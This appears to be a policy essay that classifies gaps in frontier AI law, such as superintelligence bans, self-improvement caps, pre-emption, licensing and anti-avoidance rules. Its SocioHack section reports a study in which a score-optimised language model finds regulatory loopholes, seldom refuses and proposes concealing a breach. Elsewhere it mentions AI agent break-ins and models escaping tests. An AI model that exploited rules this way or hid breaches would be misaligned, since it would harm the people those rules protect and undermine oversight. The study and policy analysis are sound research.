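The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would start immediately and end once the new department had a full staff and clear rules (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Companies would then need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and obtain final approval before public deployment (Roll Call, 2026, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*). These two steps resemble the two stages of nuclear licensing. The pause has no fixed end date, so a president who opposed the department could prolong it by not hiring anyone.

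### Where the drafts could leak

The Sanders–Casar bill defines superintelligence partly as a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. Applying that definition requires someone to list the domains and choose which humans to compare the system with. If the department tested 100 domains, a model that beat people in 49 of them would fall outside this part of the definition. A developer could keep a model below the threshold by leaving material on a few subjects out of its training, or by building two models that each beat people in 45 domains and worked as a pair. The sponsors' earlier summary was harder to evade because it covered systems that match human performance and systems that someone could easily modify to qualify. Reports on the bill as introduced mention only systems that exceed human performance.

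The second part of the bill's definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would include some models that the first part missed, but this ability is hard to test for safely.

The bill's definition of precursor traits is too broad. It covers any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six, including the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, to deceive humans, and to help design weapons of mass destruction. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, inside a company or outside it. Reason objects that the bill would outlaw models people already use, because its sponsors describe current models as able to automate AI research and hack into computers.

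A ban this broad is a problem for developers, but it could also create a loophole, because rules that ban too much tend to acquire exceptions. To avoid shutting down the whole industry, a department would have to read "automate" narrowly, for instance as covering only research in which no human takes part. A developer could then avoid the ban by having an employee approve each experiment without reading the proposal. Khanna's bill could have the same weakness, since part of it targets models that change their own objectives or shutdown controls without human involvement. A better definition would be based on how much of the work AI does and whether a person could realistically have checked it.

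The threshold of 10^25 operations would also have the known problems of computing thresholds. It is lower than the states' threshold, so the pause would affect many more models from the start.

California's cap avoids having to define superintelligence, but it needs other definitions. According to Focal News, it would limit the *share* of computing power that a lab devotes to self-improvement. A lab could therefore do more self-improvement under the same cap by adding chips. If the cap were 10%, a lab with 1 million chips could use 100,000 of them, and 300,000 if it expanded to 3 million. The emergency services office could prevent this increase by lowering the cap to about 3.3%, provided it knew how many chips the lab had. Quarterly adjustment is a strength of the proposal because it would let the office respond to such tactics without new legislation.

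The meaning of "self-improvement" is also unclear. When an AI agent fixes a bug in software that the company uses both to train models and to serve customers, the company could record the computing under either use, and would usually choose the one without a cap. It could also pay a firm outside the top five to run the experiments. The bill therefore needs an anti-avoidance rule covering work that others do on a lab's behalf, much as Illinois treats people acting in concert as one person. "Fastest-moving" is also an odd criterion because it gives a lab near fifth place a reason to publish less impressive results.

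Casar has talked about a "skinny bill" in the next Congress that would address only recursive self-improvement. The current bill would be a poor model for it, because it uses the term only once and doesn't define it. KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a state package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, which will also need a definition.

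### How federal pre-emption could create gaps

Congress can override state laws with federal ones, which lawyers call pre-emption. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the usual proposal for AI as replacing state laws with national standards. Pre-emption would leave a gap wherever the federal statute overrode a state rule without setting a federal rule on the same matter.

Suppose Congress barred the states from regulating frontier models for three years and enacted a federal duty to publish safety frameworks, but nothing on incidents. California's duty to report critical safety incidents would lapse with no replacement. This would be a deliberate omission if Congress had debated incident reporting and decided against it. If Congress had simply written a broad clause, it would have created a lacuna by accident, which is quite likely when a clause is broad. Bloomberg Government's *State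 Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025) reported that, by the consumer group Public Citizen's count, an earlier proposal would have blocked at least 200 state laws on subjects from deepfakes to self-driving cars.

The Senate left that proposal, a five-year ban, out of the president's tax bill in July 2025. In December 2025, congressional leaders kept a ten-year version out of the annual defence bill, partly because some Republicans objected (Belanger, 2025, *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*). Trump then signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, where judges can strike them down. The order itself cannot repeal them. The department has since joined a suit by Elon Musk's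 company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

The latest serious attempt is the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in draft in June 2026. It would pre-empt state AI laws for three years (Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026)). Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, notes that the draft would also create a national regulatory framework and argues that pre-emption will need votes from both parties. Congress had not enacted it by early December. Bills that have not passed expire when this Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors of this bill and of the proposed bans would have to start again.

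The case for pre-emption is reasonable, since a developer cannot easily build a different model for each state. One sentence in the statute could reduce the risk of new gaps by providing that a state rule lapses only when a federal rule on the same matter takes effect.

### International proposals

A country that licensed its own developers would still be exposed to models from elsewhere. In November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A week later, Britain announced that it would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the UK Prime Minister's Office, lists the compact's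 subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

Both are calls for an agreement, and neither binds anyone yet. Even a signed framework would fill the gap in American law only if Congress turned it into law or the Senate approved a treaty with enforceable terms. Neither step seems likely soon, because Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, as Roll Call reported.

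### The case against licensing

Supporters of licensing sometimes pass over its costs. The most familiar objection is competition with China. A licence binds only developers within the government's reach, and the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders can’t and won’t stop AI development, and that’s good* argues that China is not slowing down. If a dangerous ability is coming anyway, Americans might be safer with a domestic company discovering it first and helping to defend against it. This argument is weaker for a model that could escape its own developer's control, because a national lead does little to reduce that risk.

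A deeper problem is that a licensing office needs a standard for "safe enough". Nuclear engineers can calculate how a reactor will behave when a pump fails, and the reactor changes little from year to year. Nobody can calculate what a model will do before its developer has trained it, and tests afterwards are unreliable. Without a workable standard, the office could refuse every application or approve any that included enough paperwork. Approval based on paperwork might be worse than no licence, since the public would trust the model more and the developer could cite the approval if sued.

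Delay also harms people who would have benefited from a better medical model or a faster way of finding software flaws, though they are harder to identify than the victims of an accident. A company that applied in March 2008 for a licence to build and run two reactors in Georgia received it in February 2012, and an AI model would be long out of date after such a wait. Large companies could afford to wait, but small ones often could not. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all called for more government oversight (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*), and sceptics may therefore suspect self-interest.

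A government that can refuse a licence can use that power to pressure developers on other matters. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use, the government would have had much more leverage if it could also have withheld permission to release Claude. A later administration might use the same power against models whose political answers it disliked. Constitutional law offers some protection, particularly for published weights and code. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that a licensing scheme for encryption source code restrained free speech, although it later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case.

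Opponents of licensing usually prefer to deal with harm once it happens. Nathan Leamer, who runs the industry-backed advocacy group Build American AI, told TechCrunch (*The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown*) that existing laws on fraud and product liability are sufficient. This is the least convincing part of the opponents' case, because those laws leave many victims of break-ins uncompensated and would do little after a catastrophe. Even some people who share the sponsors' fears want something milder than a ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary".

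### Notice first, approval later

The objections about standards and political power are strong enough that Congress should not require a full licence yet. But they are much weaker against a system in which developers give notice and a regulator has a limited power to object. American drug trials work this way. A company that wants to test a new drug on people sends its plan to the Food and Drug Administration and can begin after 30 days unless the agency puts the trial on hold.

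A statute for frontier models could require each large developer to notify an agency 30 days before it starts a very large training run, releases a new frontier model or hands a major part of its AI research to AI agents. The agency could order a delay only on grounds listed in the statute, such as evidence that a model had escaped from a test, and would have to give written reasons that a court could review quickly. If the agency did nothing, the developer could go ahead. The agency would sometimes miss a dangerous model because it would know less than the developer, but it would see the plans in advance, which no American official now has a right to do.

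The lacuna on AI that builds better AI needs a new rule. The first should require developers to measure and report how much of their research AI carries out and how much computing power they use for it, under definitions that an agency can revise. Congress could then use those reports to decide where to set a cap. On licensing, Congress first has to decide whether it agrees with the White House, and a recorded vote would settle whether Congress itself chose to leave licensing out of the law.

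## Which fix fits which gap

The right fix depends largely on the type of gap, and lawmakers who misjudge the type can lose years. Advance notice and reports on automated research would both take an act of Congress, and no agency or court can create a licensing system. Some other gaps need much less. An agency can repair an export limit, for example, with powers it already has.

### The eight cases side by side

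Export controls and permission to train or release each take two rows in the table because each contains two gaps of different types.

| Case | Type of gap | Evidence for the type | Who can act | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips redesigned for China | Loophole | Nvidia made the A800 for Chinese buyers, with the restricted chip's processing score and slower links | BIS | Change what the limit measures |
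| Chips rented abroad | Lacuna, partly filled | The export statute covers items that move, and a rental moves nothing | Congress, then BIS | A power over remote access |
| Thresholds of compute and revenue | Mostly under-inclusive rules | Capable models and rich start-ups fall below the lines, with no known case of avoidance | European Commission; state legislatures | Designation of models below the line; a test of spending as well as revenue |
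| Unreleased models in the EU | Uncertain scope | The Commission and several legal experts read the same Act differently | Commission, then EU legislators | Guidance, then a narrow duty to report |
| Incident reports in three states | Under-inclusive rule | Most categories require injury or worse, though the law aims to reveal emerging risks | State legislatures | A wider definition that an agency can extend |
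| Developers' safety frameworks | Deliberate omission on content; under-inclusive rule on vague wording | California's legislators chose transparency over fixed standards, but wanted objective reporting | State legislatures | Rules on form, and annual audits |
| Audits that developers promise voluntarily | Lacuna in federal law | No federal rule requires them, and Congress has not decided against one | Congress | A statutory duty |
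| Break-ins by AI agents | Lacuna in criminal law | Hacking offences require intent, and no person intended the break-ins | Legislatures | A narrow offence, and strict liability for agents that developers run themselves |
| Licences to train or release | Deliberate omission by the White House; Congress undecided | The June order states that it authorizes no licensing requirement | Congress | Advance notice, and a recorded vote on licensing |
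| AI that builds better AI | Lacuna | No American lawmaking body appears to have considered a rule and rejected it | Congress | A duty to measure and report, then perhaps a cap |

The redesigned chips are the only clear loophole in the table, although critics have also used the word for rented chips and voluntary audits.

A legislature appears in every row except the first, but lawmakers can deal with thresholds, unreleased models, incident reports and safety frameworks by amending existing acts, so they do not need nine new statutes.

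### Rules and standards

Whoever closes a gap has to decide how exact the new wording should be. A food safety law can require shops to keep milk below 5°C, which is a rule, or to keep it at a safe temperature, which is a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a court or regulator decides what a standard requires afterwards.

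Rules usually cost more to write, because somebody has to find out that 5°C is the right number. Standards cost more to use, because every shopkeeper has to work out what is safe and a court may have to decide whether the shopkeeper was right. Let R and S be the costs of writing the rule and the standard, and r and s the costs of applying each of them once. The rule is cheaper overall if the number of applications, n, is large enough:

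n > (R − S) / (s − r)

Suppose, using invented figures, that an exact rule on isolating AI models during hacking tests costs $10 million to develop and $50,000 to apply to each test. A standard requiring "reasonable precautions" costs $1 million to write and $500,000 to apply to each test. After 20 tests, the rule is cheaper overall. Six developers that each ran four tests a year would pass that number within a year. But if new models made the rule obsolete every six months, it would govern only 12 tests before someone had to develop another, and the standard would be cheaper.

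Kaplow treats the amount of detail as a separate choice. A threshold of 10^26 operations is a simple rule, and adding a long list of which operations count makes it a detailed one. A rule that covers too little may therefore need more detail rather than vaguer wording.

Standards have a weakness in an industry with a few large companies. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) finds that companies that are large relative to their market will act strategically to influence the eventual standard, which they cannot do with a rule. If a regulator judged "reasonable precautions" by what leading AI developers actually did, those developers would have a reason to limit their precautions.

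### Who should complete the law

*Incomplete Law* (Pistor and Xu, 2003) starts from the premise that no legislature can specify every harmful act in advance, so someone always has to complete the law later. It describes two kinds of incompleteness. Tort law, which makes people compensate those they wrong, names broad outcomes such as property damage but not the acts that might cause them. Criminal codes usually list specific acts, such as theft and embezzlement, and inevitably miss others that do similar harm.

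Courts wait for someone to bring a case, usually after the harm, while regulators can investigate and write rules on their own initiative. Pistor and Xu therefore divide the work between courts and regulators according to how fast the field changes, how well anyone can describe the harmful acts in standard terms, and how much those acts harm outsiders. The last column of the table applies their scheme to frontier AI.

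| Who completes the law | When they are the best choice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Lawmakers can describe the acts in advance, and it would be unfair to make the rule afterwards | The crime of recklessly running an agent that breaks in |
| Courts | The acts are too varied to describe, and case law can keep up with change | Whether a developer took enough care in a particular test |
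| Regulator | The legislature would be too slow and the courts too late | The list of incidents that developers must report |

Pistor and Xu assume that all three bodies want what is best for society and set aside the risk that an industry will capture its regulator. That is a large assumption for frontier AI, where the companies have lobbied state legislators and helped to write the White House accord. But the risk of capture does not make courts any faster, so it is mainly a reason to limit a regulator's discretion and publish its decisions.

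### Interpretation and analogy

Pistor and Xu recount how different legal systems responded when some people in the late nineteenth century hooked their homes up to power lines without paying. German law defined theft as taking a thing that belonged to someone else, and Germany's highest court acquitted the defendants because it did not consider electricity a thing. It held that extending the law by analogy would punish people for something no law had forbidden. In April 1900, the legislature amended the criminal code to cover taking energy. English and American courts asked instead whether someone could appropriate electricity, which made it easier to apply the existing law. New York eventually adopted a broad offence of "theft of services", which also covers riding public transport without paying.

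English and American courts use purposive interpretation, or something close to it, to settle the case in front of them without new legislation. Analogy goes further by extending a rule to a case outside its wording because that case is like the ones the rule covers in the ways that matter.

Both methods need an existing rule with a purpose that covers the conduct, so they suit rules whose scope is uncertain and some under-inclusive rules. They are much weaker in criminal law. A civil court could reason by analogy from the liability of a tiger's owner to that of an AI agent's developer, but a criminal court should not. It is also hard to predict how far judges will go. In 1993, an English court refused to extend the case law on electricity to people who had fraudulently used telephone lines.

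### A regulator's guidance

In guidance, the regulator tells companies how it interprets the law and when it will act. This is the quickest fix when a law's scope is unclear, since most companies would rather follow a published interpretation than test it in court.

The regulator can also revise guidance easily. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) finds that the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models take a different position on a number of points from the working paper it had published for consultation earlier that year. Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act obligations on general purpose AI model providers* notes that the Commission itself calls training compute an imperfect proxy for a model's abilities and may change its approach.

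This flexibility makes guidance less reliable for a developer planning a model that will take a year to build. Guidance also can't add a duty that the statute lacks, so it can't fill a lacuna.

### Amending the rule

A targeted amendment changes the wording that leaves a known case outside the rule, as the German provision on energy did. It is the standard fix for an under-inclusive rule or a loophole. Companies can see exactly what has changed. Pistor and Xu note that a full revision of a statute typically takes years, although an agency can amend its own regulations faster.

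An amendment works well when the missing case is stable. If a state requires developers to report stolen model weights, a thief cannot redesign the theft so that the developer no longer has to report it. An amendment works less well against a company that can change its product, as Nvidia did twice. A broad offence like New York's lasts longer because it covers methods nobody has thought of yet, but judges have to decide which acts it leaves out.

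### A general rule against avoidance

An anti-avoidance rule lets the authorities disregard an arrangement that complies with the wording of another rule but defeats that rule's purpose. It is designed for loopholes and has been used most in tax law.

Deans Knight, a struggling Canadian drug research and food additives company, had about $90 million in unused losses and other tax credits. Canada lets a company deduct old losses from later profits, but generally not after a new owner takes control and changes the business. The investment firm Matco therefore made a deal that gave it considerable influence over Deans Knight without a majority of the voting shares. Deans Knight became an investment business and claimed nearly $65 million in deductions and credits.

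The deal obeyed the text, but the tax authorities denied the deductions under Canada's general anti-avoidance rule. In *Deans Knight Income Corp. v. Canada* (2023), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the denial by seven judges to one, because Matco had achieved the "functional equivalent" of control. Parliament did not have to foresee this deal or amend the provision on losses.

Article 13 of the EU's Digital Markets Act applies the idea to technology companies. The Act's main duties fall on "gatekeepers", very large platforms identified partly by numerical thresholds. Under the text reproduced in Prighter's *Practices of Gatekeepers that limit contestability or are unfair*, a company may not divide up its services by contractual, technical or any other means to get around the thresholds. The Commission can demand information when it suspects this, and can still designate the company as a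 gatekeeper.

A similar clause would suit thresholds for training compute. If two nominally separate companies each used 6 × 10^25 operations on parts of the same model to stay below 10^26, the regulator could add the figures. Illinois already has a limited version for people acting in concert. The clause should not cover a developer that trains a smaller model, because the threshold allows that.

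An anti-avoidance rule can't fill a lacuna, because it applies only when someone has defeated the purpose of an existing rule. It also doesn't help when a rule is under-inclusive and people fall outside it by chance.

### Delegated rulemaking and new statutes

With delegated rulemaking, the legislature sets a law's purpose and limits and lets an agency fill in the details. The agency can then change a threshold or add a type of incident without a new vote. Designation is a related power that applies to one company or product at a time. Under the Digital Markets Act, the Commission began proceedings on iPadOS, Apple's tablet operating system, even though it fell below some of the Act's thresholds, according to the International Center for Law & Economics. The Center also complains that the criteria for such decisions are unclear and that companies face a stricter test when rebutting a designation.

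Agencies do not always act as fast as they could. Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* describes how American rulemaking has accumulated so many procedures that agencies often avoid it and rely on informal guidance. In Europe, Bertuzzi described the Commission's slowness to update its compute threshold as an early test of whether the AI Act can keep up with the market. Deadlines for regular reviews would help, as would requiring agencies to explain a decision to change nothing.

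A lacuna needs a new statute, because only a statute can create a duty, a crime or an agency where none exists. A legislature also needs one to reverse its own deliberate omission. The new statute will be incomplete too and may create several loopholes, so lawmakers should include a delegated power and an anti-avoidance clause from the start.

### The SocioHack experiment

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (June 2026), Liu, Mou and colleagues tested how easily an AI model can find loopholes. They built 72 simulated rule systems, called SocioHack. Thirty-two were based on real regulations whose loopholes authorities had later closed, on matters such as insider trading, drug patents and airline tickets. The researchers removed the amendments that closed the loopholes, or "patches", and kept them as an answer key. Another 20 systems were invented institutions with planted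 loopholes, and the last 20 moved those same loopholes to fictional worlds.

The main model was Qwen3-30B, a fairly small Chinese model with 30 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning and never asked it to look for loopholes. Each round went as follows:

1. The model read the rules, its role, the scoring system and any patches so far, then wrote six plans for getting a high score.
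2. A second AI model worked out which actions each plan involved and what would happen, and calculated a score.
3. A plan that broke a rule or patch earned nothing. A valid plan earned more if it beat the best score so far and if it ranked highly among the six.
4. Training adjusted the model towards the plans that had earned more.
5. The system wrote a patch against each successful exploit and added it to the rules for the next round.

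After ten rounds, or 60 plans for each rule system, Liu and colleagues compared the plans with the answer key to measure recall, the share of real patches whose matching loophole the model had found. They also tested three methods that did not train the model, allowing each the same number of plans.

| Method | Historical rules | Invented institutions | Fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 plans at once, with no feedback | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
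| Repeated attempts that take account of patches | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Combining and altering the best plans | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

The trained model did best on the historical rules, where it found 61.25% of the loopholes, and about 91% of the strategies it found matched a real patch. The best alternative was the untrained model, which found 53.75%, so training added only 7.5 percentage points. The trained model did not come first on the other two sets. Four other models given the same training found between 46% and 52% of the historical loopholes.

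In the airline example, the model played a traveler looking for the cheapest fare. One of its plans matched nine of the ten later amendments. The plan was to book a connecting flight and leave at the stopover, which can cost less than a direct ticket there, and to take only hand luggage so that no suitcase went on to the final destination.

Patches mostly redirected the model's search for loopholes. Liu and colleagues extended the training to 100 rounds for five of the historical systems. For drug patents, the model found 64 different loopholes while the rules accumulated 58 patches. Many patches banned a visible detail without fixing the underlying weakness, so later plans often used the same trick, reworded to comply. Multiplying the penalties for bad outcomes by 20 delayed the first success but barely changed recall.

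The patches did have some effect. Scores peaked early and then declined in four of the five systems, and in four of them no plan passed in the final round. A long enough list of patches may eventually make a loophole unprofitable, though companies would then have to comply with dozens of extra provisions.

The models' own safeguards offered little protection. Models often refused when asked bluntly to hack the system and find a loophole, but almost never refused when the task was to get a high score. When Liu and colleagues asked the trained model to review the loopholes it had found, it flagged only 37% of them as exploitative.

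### What a simulation can show about real law

SocioHack shows that a small model can find many weaknesses in a written rule when it is optimizing only for a high score. This makes it cheaper to look for loopholes, which used to require expensive lawyers. Frontier developers have much stronger models than the one in the experiment. The paper also supports the view that a patch should target the reason an exploit works, as BIS did when it dropped the condition on link speed instead of banning the A800 by name.

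The experiment does not show that the plans would work in real life. The simulator checked them against the text of the rules and patches, with no judge who could reject a plan for defeating a rule's purpose, so Deans Knight's deal might have scored very well. The results also don't show how well an anti-avoidance rule would have held up, which is an obvious thing to test next.

The model may also have remembered some of the historical loopholes, since people had written about them publicly. The fictional worlds are a partial check on this, and the untrained model did well there too, but someone had planted their loopholes for a model to find.

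Not every plan in the experiment is clearly a loophole, either. The airline plan included advice not to link frequent flyer accounts to these bookings, which helps travelers avoid detection. People who comply with a rule seldom need to hide what they are doing, so this advice looks more like a way to conceal a breach.

The AI judge seems fairly reliable at matching plans to patches, as it agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 sampled pairs. But the 61.25% recall covers only loopholes that somebody had already noticed, so the model may have found a larger or smaller share of all the loopholes in those rules. Liu and colleagues present the results as evidence for a mechanism, not as a measure of real economic damage.

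They also suggest that lawmakers could use the method on a draft law before it takes effect, with human experts checking the results. This would be sensible for the bills on self-improving AI, whose definitions look easy to get around. A few days of simulated attacks would be a short delay compared with waiting a year for an amendment.

### The cost of a wrong diagnosis

Officials who mistake a lacuna for a loophole tend to stretch an old rule to cover it. In September 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention banned many evictions nationwide under a 1944 statute that mentions measures such as fumigation and pest extermination. The Supreme Court ended the ban in August 2021, holding that Congress would have to authorize it, and Congress never passed a replacement.

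The ban still protected tenants for almost a year, so stretching a rule can be worthwhile as a stopgap. The main danger is that legislators will treat the problem as solved. Suppose an agency stretches a rule in January 2027, a court strikes it down two years later, and a statute takes three years to pass. If Congress waits for the ruling, nothing will cover the conduct from January 2029 until January 2032. If Congress starts work in January 2027, the gap will last only one year. Congress took the better approach with rented chips, since it was already considering a bill when BIS issued its rule.

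The opposite mistake is to write a new statute for a loophole or a breach. BIS fixed its chip limits within a year of the first A800, while the bill on remote access has been before Congress since 2024 without becoming law. If officials had asked Congress for a new statute on redesigned chips, Nvidia could have kept selling them for much longer.

A new statute is even less useful against a breach. If the Commission is right that OpenAI had to report the RubyGems incident and didn't, a second reporting duty would not have produced a report. Adding a duty also won't improve enforcement by an office that has too few investigators.

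An unnecessary statute can also weaken the existing rule. If the EU passed a new duty to report attacks by AI agents, a company accused of breaking the existing reporting duty could argue that it didn't cover such attacks, because otherwise the EU wouldn't have needed a new one. Legislators can limit this risk by stating that the new statute only clarifies the law, but a court may not accept this.

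When it is unclear which kind of gap the law has, it usually makes sense to start with the quickest lawful fix while preparing the slower one. The exception is a gap the legislature left on purpose. An agency that fills such a gap is overruling the legislature, so the case for a rule should be made to legislators.

### Do the categories blur?

Loopholes and breaches can be hard to tell apart. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) examines how companies might respond to the EU AI Act with "avoision", conduct on the line between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. One of its three tiers of avoision includes efforts to stay outside the Act's scope. A company engaged in avoision may not know whether it has found a loophole or committed a breach.

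It is often impossible to prove whether a company fell outside a rule on purpose, so an under-inclusive rule can be hard to tell from a loophole. The same amendment fixes both, and the company's motive matters mainly for an anti-avoidance rule or a penalty. The distinction between uncertain scope and a lacuna matters much more, because guidance can resolve uncertain scope but cannot fill a lacuna. People who disagree about which of these they face can still agree to issue guidance while they draft an amendment.

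### Is general law enough?

Dickinson argues that existing law is usually enough. Fraud law applies to fraud committed through a website, and consumer protection law already covers online designs that trick people into subscriptions. For accidents involving AI, courts can use negligence or strict liability. They can also presume carelessness when an accident is of a kind that ordinarily happens only through carelessness, leaving the defendant to prove otherwise. This presumption could help a victim of an AI break-in, since the developer holds most of the evidence.

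Dickinson also warns that special statutes can entrench large companies. Mississippi's age-verification law for social media led Bluesky, a small competitor to the major platforms, to stop operating in the state.

This is a good reason to look for an existing rule before declaring a lacuna, and general law covers much of the harm from break-ins. But it mostly acts after the harm, when someone sues. An escape that hurt nobody would not lead to a negligence claim, so a regulator would not learn of it that way. Pistor and Xu also cite the economist Steven Shavell's point that liability encourages care as long as the harm is smaller than the defendant's total assets. The harm from a catastrophe could easily exceed any developer's assets. General law therefore suits ordinary accidents better than the extreme risks that the frontier laws address.

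### Do vague standards burden honest companies?

A company that wants to comply but can't tell what a standard requires may spend a lot on lawyers or abandon a harmless project. York University's *The GAAR applied* (2023), a comment on the Deans Knight ruling, accepts that a general anti-avoidance rule always brings some uncertainty.

*General anti-abuse rule (GAAR) guidance* (2020), from the tax authority HMRC, sets out several safeguards in Britain's version for tax. HMRC must prove that an arrangement is abusive, meaning that it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action", so the taxpayer wins if reasonable people could disagree. HMRC must also get an independent panel's opinion before it finally applies the rule, and courts can consider what was established practice at the time. The rule doesn't cover ordinary choices, such as running a business through a company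 instead of as a sole trader.

A frontier AI law could copy all of this. Developers would still have an exact threshold for everyday planning, and the regulator would use the standard only against contrived arrangements. An honest developer that distilled a model to make it cheaper to run would have little to fear. The burden would be heavier if the main duties were vague, so lawmakers should keep those duties exact wherever they know what to require.
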